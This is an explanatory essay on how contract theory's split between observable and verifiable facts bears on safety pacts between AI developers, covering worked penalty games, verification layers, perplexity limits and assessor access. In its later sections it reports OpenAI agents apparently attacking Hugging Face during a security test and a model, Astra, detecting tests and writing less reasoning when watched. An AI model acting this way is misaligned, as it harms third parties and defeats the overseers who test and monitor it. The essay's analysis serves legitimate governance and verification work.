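# What rivals can observe and what outsiders can verify: contract theory and pacts between AI developers

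## What is the difference between observing a breach and being able to prove it?

Contract theory is the branch of economics that studies how people and firms write agreements and how they handle what those agreements leave unsettled. Much of it concerns information. Two firms that deal closely with each other often know things about each other that no judge knows. A promise about such things is hard to enforce, even when both firms know that one of them has broken it.

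The *developers* that train the most capable ("frontier") AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, face the same difficulty. A *pact* is an agreement between rival developers on safety or the pace of development, whether or not it is legally binding. It might require each developer to finish a set of tests before releasing a model, or to keep its training runs below a certain size. Each developer will want to know whether the others are complying, and whether it could prove a breach to someone with the power to act on it.

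Economists call a fact *observable* when the parties to the agreement, including the rival, know it. A fact is *verifiable* when a party can establish it, at tolerable cost and with tolerable error, before an outsider who can impose consequences. This outsider, the *adjudicator*, may be a court, an arbitrator, an expert panel or an agency. Suppose a developer skips a round of tests it had promised, and its rival hears of this from engineers who have changed employers. Both companies know of the breach, so it is observable. If the engineers will not testify and the surviving records don't show whether the tests were run, it is not verifiable.

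Hart and Holmstrom (1987), in their survey *The theory of contracts*, trace this distinction to a gap in knowledge between the parties to a contract and outsiders such as the courts. This differs from a gap between the parties themselves, as when an employer cannot tell how hard an employee works.

### Where the distinction arose

Hart (2016) dates the work to the early summer of 1983 in his Nobel Prize lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control*. He and Sanford Grossman had begun to ask why one firm would ever buy another instead of contracting with it, which is a question about the limits of contracts.

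Grossman and Hart answered three years later in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (1986), which models two firms whose managers sign a contract and then each make an investment aimed at the relationship. The managers later make production decisions, and the gains follow. One example is a power station built next to a coal mine. Each manager sees what the other has invested, but a court cannot verify it, either because the investment is too complicated to describe or because it consists of managerial effort. If a court could verify everything, the contract could require each manager to invest the efficient amount or pay the other a large penalty. Because it can't, the contract does little more than settle who owns which assets, and the owner decides whatever the contract leaves open. As a result, the managers generally invest inefficient amounts, even though neither has hidden anything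 from the other.

A contract of this kind is an *incomplete contract*, one that is silent or vague about circumstances that matter to the parties. Grossman and Hart assumed that no part of a firm's performance is contractible. They called this assumption very strong, because some of the performance shows up in verifiable profits, and a buyer and a seller who cannot specify quality can surely specify quantity. They adopted it as a first step because the case where performance is partly contractible was hard to analyse.

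Oliver Hart and John Moore gave the idea a sharper legal form in *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation* (1988). They assume, according to Tirole's *Incomplete Contracts* (1999), that when a trade fails to happen, the courts cannot find out whose fault it was. A pact could end the same way, with both developers racing, each blaming the other for starting, and an adjudicator able to establish only that the pact has failed. The adjudicator could then only punish both or neither, and the prospect of either would do little to deter a developer that is considering moving first.

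In his paper reviewing the field after a decade of such models, Tirole lists the cost of enforcement as one of three standard explanations for incomplete contracts, along with unforeseen contingencies and the cost of writing terms down. He also points out that when economists call something "observable but nonverifiable", they usually assume that the parties have no procedure for bringing out in court what they both know. The phrase doesn't formally imply this, and Tirole and Eric Maskin have challenged the assumption.

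None of this founding work concerns AI, so its implications for AI developers must be inferred. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) applies incomplete contracting to the problem of aligning an AI system with what its designers want, not to pacts between developers.

### Why a term about an unverifiable fact fails

In ordinary enforcement, the parties name an event and a penalty, and the penalty applies once a court finds that the event happened. If a court cannot make that finding, the promise has no legal force, however clearly the parties worded it.

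Hart and Holmstrom illustrate this with an extreme case, a sale in which nobody can prove whether delivery took place. The buyer values the item at more than the price and the seller can supply it for less, so both want the deal. But if the seller delivers first, the buyer can deny receiving it and refuse to pay. If the buyer pays first, the seller can keep the money and claim to have delivered. A court would hear the same two accounts whether or not the complaint was honest, so parties who have only the court to rely on do not trade.

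They also give a less extreme numerical example. A buyer and a seller each choose a high or a low investment before they trade, and a high investment costs 1.9. If both choose high, the goods are worth 10 to the buyer and cost the seller 6 to supply, which leaves a joint gain of 0.2 after both investments. If only one chooses high, the goods are worth 9 and cost 7 to supply, and the joint gain is 0.1. Both parties see the investments and the quality of the goods. The court can see only whether the buyer accepted the goods, so the contract can set only a price for acceptance and a price for rejection.

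The gap between those prices has to be at least 7.9, or the seller would rather invest nothing and deliver something useless. It can be at most 8.1, or the buyer would rather invest nothing and reject. If the seller chooses the low investment, it saves 1.9 and spends only 1 more on supply. The buyer still accepts, because the goods are worth 9 and accepting costs only about 8 more than rejecting. The buyer has the same incentive to underinvest, so the best available contract gets only one of them to invest properly, and half the possible gain is lost. The court can see that the buyer accepted, but the buyer accepts whether or not the seller cheated, so a penalty tied to acceptance cannot single out cheating.

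Contracts can still help in such situations. According to *Contributions of Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmström to Contract Theory*, they cannot enforce the desired behaviour directly and must work through incentives, such as money, career prospects or the allocation of control and property. Rival developers that remain separate companies can offer each other fewer of these incentives than an employer can offer its staff.

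### A worked example with two developers

A small game shows how much proof a pact needs. Two developers each choose to hold back or race. The payoffs are illustrative and in arbitrary units. Each cell lists the developer's own payoff first and its rival's second.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer holds back** | 10, 10 | 2, 14 |
| **Developer races** | 14, 2 | 5, 5 |

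Without a pact, a developer does better by racing whatever its rival does. It gets 14 rather than 10 if the rival holds back, and 5 rather than 2 if the rival races. So both race and get 5 each, although each would get 10 if both held back.

Suppose they sign a pact to hold back and appoint an adjudicator. The adjudicator is fallible. It finds a breach with probability *p* if there was one and with probability *q* if there was none. On each finding it imposes a penalty *F* on the developer concerned, and the penalty is destroyed, not paid to the rival (a fine that goes to neither of them would have this effect). A developer whose rival holds back can then expect 10 − *qF* from holding back as well, and 14 − *pF* from racing. Holding back is the better reply, or at least as good, when

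(*p* − *q*)*F* ≥ 4.

The 4 is the gain from racing while the rival holds back. If the rival also races, the gain is only 3 (5 minus 2). A penalty that satisfies the condition therefore makes holding back the better choice in both cases, so the developers do not need to trust each other for the pact to hold.

Whether the pact benefits the developers depends on how accurate the adjudicator is. If *p* = 0.5 and *q* = 0.1, the adjudicator catches half of all breaches and wrongly condemns one complier in ten. The penalty must then be at least 10. At that penalty, a complier loses 1 on average to mistaken findings and expects 9, far more than the 5 it would get without a pact. With *p* = 0.3 and *q* = 0.2, the penalty must be 40, so a complier loses 8 on average to mistaken findings and expects only 2. This pact deters racing just as well as the first, but it leaves both developers worse off than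 having no pact, so sensible developers would not sign it.

In general the smallest sufficient penalty is 4/(*p* − *q*), which leaves a complier with 10 − 4*q*/(*p* − *q*). This exceeds 5, making the pact worth having, only if *p* is more than 1.8 times *q*. The pact's value to a complier therefore depends on the ratio of the two probabilities, even though the size of the penalty depends on their difference. If an adjudicator caught only one breach in twenty but never condemned the innocent, compliers would keep their full 10, but the penalty would have to be 80, and a developer may not have that much to lose. If no adjudicator can impose more than 20, *p* must exceed *q* by at least 0.2.

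When *p* equals *q*, no penalty works, whether both are 0 or both are 0.9, because the finding carries no information about what the developer did. In the example, this is what it means for a fact to be unverifiable. The formula doesn't include what the developers themselves know, so the pact fails even if each is certain that the other raced. When *p* and *q* differ, verifiability is a matter of degree, and a term is best judged by both the gap between them and their levels.

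These results depend partly on the penalty being destroyed. If each developer's penalty went to its rival instead, compliers would on average collect as much from mistaken findings as they paid, and the condition for deterrence would stay the same. But each developer would then profit from any finding against the other and so have a reason to manufacture accusations, which would raise *q*.

### Evidence, cost and the adjudicator

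Both probabilities depend on what evidence exists, which the parties can partly control. *"Observable" and "verifiable"* (Lind and Nyström 2007) mentions Swedish construction firms that photograph each step of an equipment installation before it is covered up, so that they can later prove to a third party that they did the work correctly. In the terms of the example, the photographs lower *q*, since an honest firm can clear itself. They may also raise *p*, once the adjudicator comes to expect photographs and treats missing ones as evidence of a breach. A developer could keep records of its safety tests for the same purpose.

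Proof also becomes more likely when more people can see how a party behaves, as Hart and Holmstrom point out. They raise this as a puzzle about reputation, asking why outsiders who know enough about a firm's conduct to stop dealing with it could not also tell a court.

Hart and Holmstrom say that describing the state of the world in enough detail for a court to verify it may be prohibitively costly, though they do not claim that unverifiable facts are impossible to prove in principle. They count the costs of anticipating what might happen, agreeing what to do about it, writing the terms clearly enough to enforce, and enforcing them. Parties do bear these costs when enough is at stake. The survey cites research on contracts between coal mines and neighbouring power stations, some running for fifty years, with quality provisions and formulas that tie the price of coal to costs and to the price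 of substitutes.

Whether a breach can be proved also depends on who judges it. Tirole notes that economists have paid little attention to the fact that human beings enforce contracts. Judges may not put enough effort into a case, they may lack the background to understand what the parties tell them, they have their own preferences and precedents, and they may collude with one side. He gives the patent system as an example of how such doubts matter. In theory, a prize equal to an invention's social value would be better than a monopoly, but patents survive because people do not trust a judge or arbitrator to work out that value. A dispute over whether a developer's safeguards were adequate would be similarly hard for a generalist court, and *p* and *q* might be close together for that court on facts that a specialist could sort out.

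The standard of proof matters too. Civil courts decide on the balance of probabilities, while criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt. A stricter standard lowers both probabilities. Suppose it lowered the first adjudicator's from 0.5 and 0.1 to 0.3 and 0.02. The necessary penalty would rise from 10 to about 14, but a complier's expected payoff would also rise, from 9 to about 9.7. The stricter standard is an improvement only if the adjudicator can impose the larger penalty.

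### An assumption of convenience?

Lind and Nyström object to the idea that parties can observe some facts but not prove them to outsiders. They argue that parties who know something know it from indications of some kind, and could have arranged in advance to record those indications for a third party. In their view, such a fact is unprovable only because the parties chose to leave it so.

Lind and Nyström test this on the effort of university teachers, which two economists had described as reasonably observable but not verifiable. They imagine a professor who hires two people to teach the same course and concludes that one worked much harder. The professor's evidence is that one updated the handouts, consulted colleagues and got good evaluations, while the other reused last year's material and copied the exam from another university's website. Lind and Nyström say all of this could be presented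 in court, and that a professor who foresaw a dispute could have added computer logs, cameras and sworn witnesses. To support this conclusion, they draw on the philosophy of language, mainly Donald Davidson's, and argue that people learn a word such as "effort" from cases anyone can see, so a term without public criteria could have no meaning.

The argument from language is the weaker part. It may establish that some evidence always exists in principle, but a pact needs *p* to exceed *q* by a good margin, on terms the parties will accept. The example of the teachers is more persuasive, but the professor drew his conclusions from signs that neither teacher had much reason to fake. Once a penalty depends on those signs, a lazy teacher can change a few handouts, leave files open on his screen and talk about the course over lunch, so an adjudicator can learn less from them than the professor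 did.

Lind and Nyström are largely right on the main point, however, and economists on the other side have conceded a good deal. Moore (2014), in *Introductory Remarks on Grossman and Hart, JPE, 1986*, calls the question of why contracts are incomplete the elephant in the room, and admits that twenty-five years of work had not produced a watertight theory. But a fact left unprovable by choice is still unprovable when the dispute comes, and the choice may be rational. Lind and Nyström themselves give reasons for it. Parties who expect to deal with each other for a long time, and who can each hurt the other later, may not need proof. They have a *self-enforcing agreement*, which holds because a party that breaches it would lose future cooperation. Recording can also make people work less well, and someone with special skills may stop using them if the record would let others copy them.

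As a rough illustration, suppose the developers in the worked example start at *p* = 0.3 and *q* = 0.2, where no pact is worth signing and each gets 5. Better records would bring them to *p* = 0.5 and *q* = 0.1, where each expects 9. Each would therefore accept a loss of up to 4 to have the records, including the expense of keeping them and the harm from whatever its rival learns by seeing them. A developer whose training methods are its main commercial advantage could easily expect to lose more than that. It would then refuse the records, and its rival would be able to see breaches but not prove them.

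## Which safety-relevant facts about a rival developer can be observed, and which can be proved?

The two managers in Grossman and Hart's model can each see what the other has invested. Rival AI developers can't, because they work in separate buildings, guard their training methods and compete for the same customers. Often only one company knows the facts that a pact would regulate, and there are some that even that company doesn't know.

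A fact about a developer can therefore be at one of four levels: verifiable, observable, *private* (known to the developer but not to its rivals), or *unknown* (even to the developer).

The table below rates ten facts on whether a rival can observe them and whether they can be proved. *Pretraining* is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a huge body of text. A model's *weights* are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them has the model. A model is *aligned* if it pursues what its developers intend, even when nobody is watching. The ratings are inferences from evidence available at the end of November 2026.

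| Fact | Who knows it | What evidence exists | How a developer could fake it | Level today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre capacity | The developer, its suppliers, rivals, analysts | Satellite images, permits, financial filings | Rent chips through another company; leave a building half empty | Verifiable, roughly |
| Compute used in a training run | The developer and, in part, its cloud provider | Job logs, cloud bills, power use | Split the run; label it as other work; use undeclared chips | Private |
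| Start date of pretraining | The developer | Job logs, internal plans, public statements | Call the first weeks an experiment; invent an earlier plan | Private |
| Release dates | Everyone | The product itself | Release to a few customers first and dispute which date counts | Verifiable |
| Behaviour of a public model | Anyone who uses it | Repeated tests by outsiders | Change settings quietly; treat known testers differently | Verifiable, for the behaviour tested |
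| Results of internal tests | The developer and any assessor it admits | Test logs, published summaries, assessors' reports | Report only the best runs; test half-heartedly | Private, with some outside checks |
| Internal use of unreleased models | The developer and any assessor it admits | Usage logs, accounts from staff | Describe capability work as safety work | Private |
| Share of research done by AI | The developer, imprecisely | The developer's own index, accounts from staff, outside reviews | Choose a convenient definition of "done by AI" | Private, and partly unknown |
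| Security of model weights | Nobody fully | Records of fixes and of test break-ins | Count trivial fixes; leave weak systems out of the tests | Private for the measures taken, unknown for the result |
| Whether a model is aligned | Nobody | Tests, records of the model's reasoning | Train the model to pass the known tests | Unknown |

None of the ten facts is clearly observable but unverifiable. Most of what rivals know for certain about each other comes from public evidence, which an adjudicator can also examine. Rivals also hear gossip from suppliers and from engineers who change employers, and may form a fair idea of when a large training run began. This is much less than the mutual knowledge that contract theorists usually assume. It suggests that developers who want a pact will have more trouble finding out what their rivals are doing than proving what both sides already know.

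### What outsiders can measure

Anyone can test a public model without the developer's consent. Tech Trenches, a blog sharply critical of Anthropic, describes several cases from 2026. On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort in Claude Code, its programming tool, from high to medium, and announced the change only in a notice inside the product. An AI director at the chip company AMD went through 6,852 sessions and found that the median length of the model's visible thinking had dropped from about 2,200 characters to 600. In May an independent tracker showed Claude Opus 4.7 scoring well below its usual level on a programming benchmark for five days running. Such evidence would convince an adjudicator that the product had changed, but it would not settle whether Anthropic had altered the model or only its settings, because the user sees much the same thing either way.

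Data centres are also hard to hide. The research institute Epoch AI estimates their capacity from satellite images, permits and company documents. Cooling equipment is visible from above and indicates how much power a site can use, which in turn indicates roughly how many chips it can run. Financial filings also give some idea of a developer's scale. National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026) reports that an amended share prospectus put Anthropic's total contractual obligations at $895.4 billion. Neither the capacity estimates nor the filings show what a developer's chips are doing.

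The compute used in a training run is the number of chips multiplied by the maximum operations per second of each chip, the share of that speed achieved in practice, and the length of the run in seconds. A site with 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second and achieving 40 per cent of that, can perform about 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days.

Suppose a pact caps training runs at 10²⁶ operations. The site could do a run three times that size, or it could spend nine-tenths of its time answering customers' questions and stay well below the cap. The satellite image would look the same either way, so capacity data cannot show whether the developer broke the cap. A site with 10,000 such chips can reach only 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations in the same period, so an outsider can use the data to rule out a breach there, unless the developer has combined the site with others or trains for much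 longer.

Developers' published figures on compute use don't close this gap. Anthropic said that safety work received 6 per cent of its compute for AI research and development in a sample week in July, and 12 per cent of the compute for research driven by AI, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. Anthropic chose the week, and an outsider cannot check either share by looking at a building.

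Closing the gap would take equipment inside the data centre or people who work there. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of verification for AI work that uses thousands of high-end chips. One is security features built into the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three rely on personnel, for example through whistleblower programmes.

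The game from the previous section shows what several layers could add. Suppose, for illustration, that each layer independently raises an alarm in half of all cases with a breach and in 5 per cent of cases without one.

| Rule for finding a breach | Breaches caught (*p*) | Compliers condemned (*q*) | Smallest sufficient penalty | What a complier expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, one alarm | 0.50 | 0.05 | 8.9 | 9.6 |
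| Six layers, any alarm | 0.98 | 0.26 | 5.6 | 8.5 |
| Six layers, at least two alarms | 0.89 | 0.03 | 4.7 | 9.8 |

If one alarm is enough to find a developer in breach, six layers catch almost every breach, but about a quarter of compliant developers are also wrongly found in breach, and compliers end up worse off than with one layer. Requiring two alarms slightly lowers the detection rate but improves every other result. This benefit depends on the layers being independent. If the same trick with job labels defeats both monitoring devices, they count as one layer.

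Baker and colleagues say that many of these technologies still need to be built or stress-tested. They also write about agreements between states, as do Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025). *Verification for International AI Governance* examines several possible agreements and how states could check each other's compliance. A state can use its intelligence services and can compel a company on its territory to admit inspectors, whereas developers that sign a pact among themselves can use only the checks that each of them consents to.

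People in and around the industry agree that the tools are missing. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter saying that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to pace frontier AI deliberately, and asking the US government to support an international effort to develop them (reprinted in full in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*). In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues are less sure that a slowdown would be wise, but also want faster work on verification so that parties who distrust each other could make agreements.

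### Anthropic's delay and its 14-day wait

On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced two limits that the company had placed on itself. Neither is part of a pact, but a pact could include similar terms. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes Anthropic's voluntary actions as first steps towards a framework that Amodei wants in legislation.

Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the main purpose was to improve weight security and alignment. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He says no safety or security incident prompted the delay.

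Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses any new frontier model to help build that model's successors. The aim is to slow *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI models build better AI models with less and less human involvement. Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* reports that Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days, though he says Anthropic may lengthen its own.

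Tech Trenches objects that outsiders can't check either limit. Outsiders never saw the original November date and won't see when pretraining starts. Anthropic alone decides when its security and alignment work is good enough to proceed. The blog also notes that Amodei mentions no one who would check the 14-day wait, log which jobs used the new model or publish that log.

The objection is right about what the public can see, but there is better evidence for the delay than a chief executive's word. Anthropic filed a share prospectus on 26 October, five weeks before the essay, and disclosed among the risks to investors that it had recently decided to delay pretraining its next base model by over a month. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that the purpose was to strengthen safeguards against the theft of weights and intellectual property. A false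 statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, which is why even Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic did move something. Staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, may also ask a company to substantiate business claims while they review its filing, according to National Law Review.

This makes it more likely that a delay occurred but does not establish how long it lasted. The length of a delay is the difference between two dates, and each date needs its own proof. The start of pretraining leaves traces, because thousands of chips begin one long job and the scheduling software records it. An assessor with access to those records could date the start closely, unless the developer had passed off the first weeks of training as an experiment.

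The original date, by contrast, was a plan. Chips arrive late and experiments fail, so a company that would have started in January anyway can claim it delayed from November. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post similarly suspects that Anthropic may have just finished pretraining other models and be moving on to the later stages of training. Another replies that an employee would expose a fake pause. That is plausible, but it requires an employee who knows the schedule and is willing to speak.

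A pact could avoid the problem by naming a date. If the pact says "no pretraining run above this size before 15 January", an adjudicator only has to establish whether such a run took place before then. Enforcing "a delay of six weeks" also requires establishing what the developer would otherwise have done. Contract theory predicts that developers who expect disputes will prefer to name a date, even if they care about the delay.

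The 14-day wait is also hard to adjudicate, because an adjudicator would need to know when training ended, whether anyone used the model during the next two weeks, and for what. The adjudicator can answer the first two questions from logs. The third is harder, because Anthropic exempts work on alignment, security and safety. An engineer might ask the new model to repair the software that monitors training runs, which makes training safer but may also make the next run faster. An honest developer and a dishonest one would both log this as safety work, so the adjudicator's *p* and *q* would be close together. A ban on all internal use for 14 days would be much easier to enforce, but would delay the safety work that the exemption protects.

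### What assessors inside a developer can establish

An outside assessor working inside the company could examine such logs. METR, a non-profit that assesses AI models, spent 12 August to 29 October inside Anthropic, and on 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other organisations. But an assessor with access may still be unable to prove its findings to outsiders. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the terms for one of the organisations, Apollo Research. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence for its conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently.

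Under such terms, an assessor can know more than the developer's rivals do but be unable to show an adjudicator the evidence for its conclusions. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. A pact would have to give the adjudicator a right to see the unredacted evidence, perhaps in confidence.

METR's work at Anthropic also shows how hard it is to measure the share of research done by AI, even from inside. By Anthropic's index, Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February, but this figure depends on what counts as leading. METR instead looked at the effect on progress. It concluded that capability on well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that Anthropic's own use of AI probably accounted for around 80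 per cent of the speed-up. It found the evidence from staff very hard to interpret. If a pact allowed AI to speed up progress by a factor of two at most, METR's range would be consistent with both compliance and a serious breach.

### A limit based on perplexity

When developers cannot write a contract term about the thing they care about, they can use a *proxy measure*, a verifiable quantity that stands in for it. Training compute is an obvious proxy for how capable a model will be, but developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same compute. For this reason, a METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) thinks perplexity is a better starting point for a limit than compute alone, though perhaps not exactly the right one.

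In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), chief scientist Jakub Pachocki proposes that developers commit to common limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements", and not cross them until they reach a concrete milestone in better understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. His example of a milestone is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble.

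Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Models process text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in a test text, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. If *p*₁, *p*₂, … *p*ₙ are the probabilities it gave to the *n* tokens that actually came next (unrelated to the adjudicator's *p*), then

log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*,

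and perplexity is *e* raised to that power. A model that gave the right token a probability of 0.5 the first time and 0.25 the second would have a log-perplexity of 1.04 and a perplexity of 2.8. Lower is better. A model that was certain of every token and always right would score 0 on the logarithmic scale.

OpenAI published scores for its models from GPT-3.5 onwards, tested on text from its own codebase. The second column below converts each score into the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gives to the correct tokens, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms.

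| Log-perplexity | Average probability of the right token | Model | What OpenAI associates with the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | 45% or more | Recent models | Transformative capabilities in fields such as cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 47% | A recent model | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
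| About 0.68 to 0.70 | 50–51% | Expected later | Further capabilities that Pachocki says he cannot predict |

Pachocki did not say where the first limit should be or when it should apply, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes. To use a common limit, developers would first have to make their scores comparable, because perplexity is an average per token and each developer has its own *tokenizer*, the program that cuts text into tokens.

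Suppose two developers test their models on the same 6,000 characters of text, and both models predict it equally well, with a total loss (the sum in the formula) of 1,170. The first developer's tokenizer cuts the text into 1,300 tokens, so its model scores 0.90 per token. The second developer's tokenizer cuts it into 1,700, so its model scores 0.69. If a pact barred scores below 0.70, only the second developer would be in breach.

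The example resembles the two companies' actual position. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a naive comparison would put Anthropic's models much closer to any fixed limit. Several OpenAI employees answered that they had not made a specific proposal and that the adjustment was not hard. The arithmetic is indeed easy, since dividing the total loss by the number of characters gives both models in the example the same score, 0.195. But the parties would have to write that unit into the pact, because the choice of unit affects which company reaches the limit first. Tokenizers may even complicate comparisons within one company. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI's series may not correct for the tokenizer OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o.

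The test data are a harder problem. OpenAI's rivals cannot run their models on its codebase without seeing the code, and OpenAI is unlikely to show it to them. Even if it did, its models might have an advantage on code written in the company's own style. A public text would avoid these problems, but a developer could train on it, deliberately or by accident, and its model would then predict the text well without being more capable. A developer that wanted to stay under a cap would instead make its model slightly worse at predicting the text. A neutral body could keep a secret text and run every developer's model on it. This would make the results comparable, but the body would still need proof that the model it received was the one the developer was building on.

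Until something like this exists, a perplexity score is private information that a developer may choose to announce. OpenAI's rivals know what score it claims but cannot recompute it. The claim has some credibility because OpenAI accepted that publishing it would give competitors a clearer picture of where it stands. An outsider may already have comparable figures for Anthropic. Nathan Calvin, whom Mowshowitz quotes, strongly suspects that METR's unredacted report contains them, though he says he has no private information.

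A comparable and verified score would still miss much of what makes a model dangerous. Pachocki acknowledges that chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in writing before it answers, greatly increases capability without lowering perplexity. Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's published graph as showing little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. On that reading, a limit set just below GPT-4's score in 2023 would have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress up to late 2025. Pachocki also warns that nobody knows how low the score can go. Near the minimum, small reductions in perplexity would correspond to larger increases in capability, so a measurement error that hardly matters today could later decide whether a developer had broken the pact.

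### What the developer itself does not know

Some terms fail because the developer does not know the fact it is supposed to report. Intruders broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, between 11 and 13 July 2026, and the company publicly disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found only on 20 July, four days after the disclosure, that its own AI agents had probably carried out the attack while it was running them in a cybersecurity test, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

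A duty to report known incidents would have required nothing of OpenAI during that time. The adjudicator would also have struggled to tell whether a silent developer had failed to notice an incident or was hiding it. A pact could instead penalise developers for incidents whether or not they knew of them. The adjudicator would then need to establish only what happened, and the victim may hold much of the evidence. Developers would have a strong reason to monitor their own models, but they would sometimes be penalised for incidents that careful monitoring could not have prevented.

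The security of model weights is partly unknown in the same way. According to Global News, Amodei says the delay helped Anthropic find and fix over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. An auditor could check that the fixes exist, but security depends on how many issues remain, which Anthropic cannot know. Many fixes may mean that its systems are now much safer, or that they were in poor shape before. A detected theft would prove that security had failed, but thefts can go unnoticed, so the absence of a known theft proves little.

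Alignment is even harder to verify, because a model may behave differently when it is being tested. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic's draft prospectus called a model's potential to detect that it is being tested a "significant limitation" on the company's ability to assess safety. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026), a popular, non-technical account from 80,000 Hours, reports that OpenAI's model Astra could detect about half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. According to the same account, the testers told OpenAI that they could not determine whether the model was safe.

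If a developer's own testers cannot tell whether a model is aligned, an adjudicator who reads their results will do no better. If a pact allowed developers to release only aligned models, *p* and *q* would be so close together that the necessary penalty might exceed what a developer could pay. A pact can instead require specific tests before release and open the full logs to an assessor, who can determine from them whether the developer ran the tests.

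## Do real contracts leave out what courts cannot verify?

Agreements between AI developers are too few and too recent to test contract theory, so the evidence comes from older industries. Economists have examined roughly a thousand contracts between investors and young companies, between drug companies and biotechnology firms, and between the US Air Force and its engine makers. They compared the terms with three predictions.

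- Payments and penalties should depend on events that a court can verify.
- When the parties care about something unverifiable, such as whether a manager makes sensible decisions, the contract should give someone the right to decide instead of prescribing the decision.
- That right should pass to another party when a verifiable signal, such as falling sales, turns bad.

The prediction about shifting control comes from a model that Philippe Aghion and Patrick Bolton published in 1992. As Kaplan and Stromberg (2003) summarise it in *Financial Contracting Theory Meets the Real World*, an entrepreneur needs an investor's money for a project. The project produces income, which a court can verify, and private benefits, which only the entrepreneur enjoys and no court can verify. The entrepreneur and the investor will therefore disagree about some decisions.

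An example with invented numbers shows why control should depend on a signal. A founder with no cash can keep a company independent or sell it. The investor gets all the money, but independence is worth 4 to the founder. In a good year, independence brings in 10 and a sale 11. In a bad year, independence brings in 2 and a sale 7. Counting the founder's 4, the company should stay independent in a good year (14 against 11) and be sold in a bad one (7 against 6). Good and bad years are equally likely, and a court can use the company's sales figures to tell which has occurred.

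| Who decides | Investor's average return | Average total value |
|---|---|---|
| The founder, always | At most 6.5 | 10.5 |
| The founder in good years, the investor in bad years | 8.5 | 10.5 |
| The investor, always | 9 | 9 |

A founder who always decides will refuse to sell in a bad year unless the investor pays at least 4, which leaves the investor with at most 3. An investor who always decides will sell even in a good year, and the founder has no cash to prevent it. If the project costs 6, the founder can keep control. If it costs 8, the investor will fund it only if the contract transfers control in bad years, and if it costs 8.8, only if the contract gives the investor full control. Aghion and Bolton likewise predict that the harder it is to raise outside money for a project, the more control the investor should have.

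### Terms that depend on provable events

Kaplan and Stromberg tested these ideas on the contracts for 213 investments that 14 venture capital firms made in 119 US companies between 1986 and 1999. About 73 per cent of the financing rounds had at least one term that depended on a later event. The share was 53 per cent excluding terms that only required a founder to stay with the company. About 17 per cent had terms tied to financial results, 9 per cent to other results such as the approval of a patent or a drug, and 11 per cent to specified actions.

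In 18 per cent of the rounds, the investors would gain control of the board if the company did badly. One contract gave them three more seats if the company's net worth fell below a threshold. Another gave them a majority if the company failed to recruit a chief executive within nine months. But under 95 per cent of the contracts, the investors would lose their special rights if the company went public on good enough terms, typically at three times the share price they had paid.

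These terms fit the predictions well, but they also show that some theorists had assumed courts could verify less than they can. In one family of models, courts cannot verify a company's profits, yet many of these contracts depend on revenue or earnings. One contract gave the founder share options once a set number of customers had bought the product and given positive feedback. A court would find positive feedback harder to check than a sales figure, but the parties evidently thought the condition was clear enough.

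In volatile and research-heavy industries, the investors' contracts relied less on explicit targets and more on vesting, under which founders earn their shares by staying in the job. Kaplan and Stromberg suggest that targets in these industries are noisier measures of performance and easier to game. With vesting, the board decides whether a founder stays, so it can judge things that no target captures.

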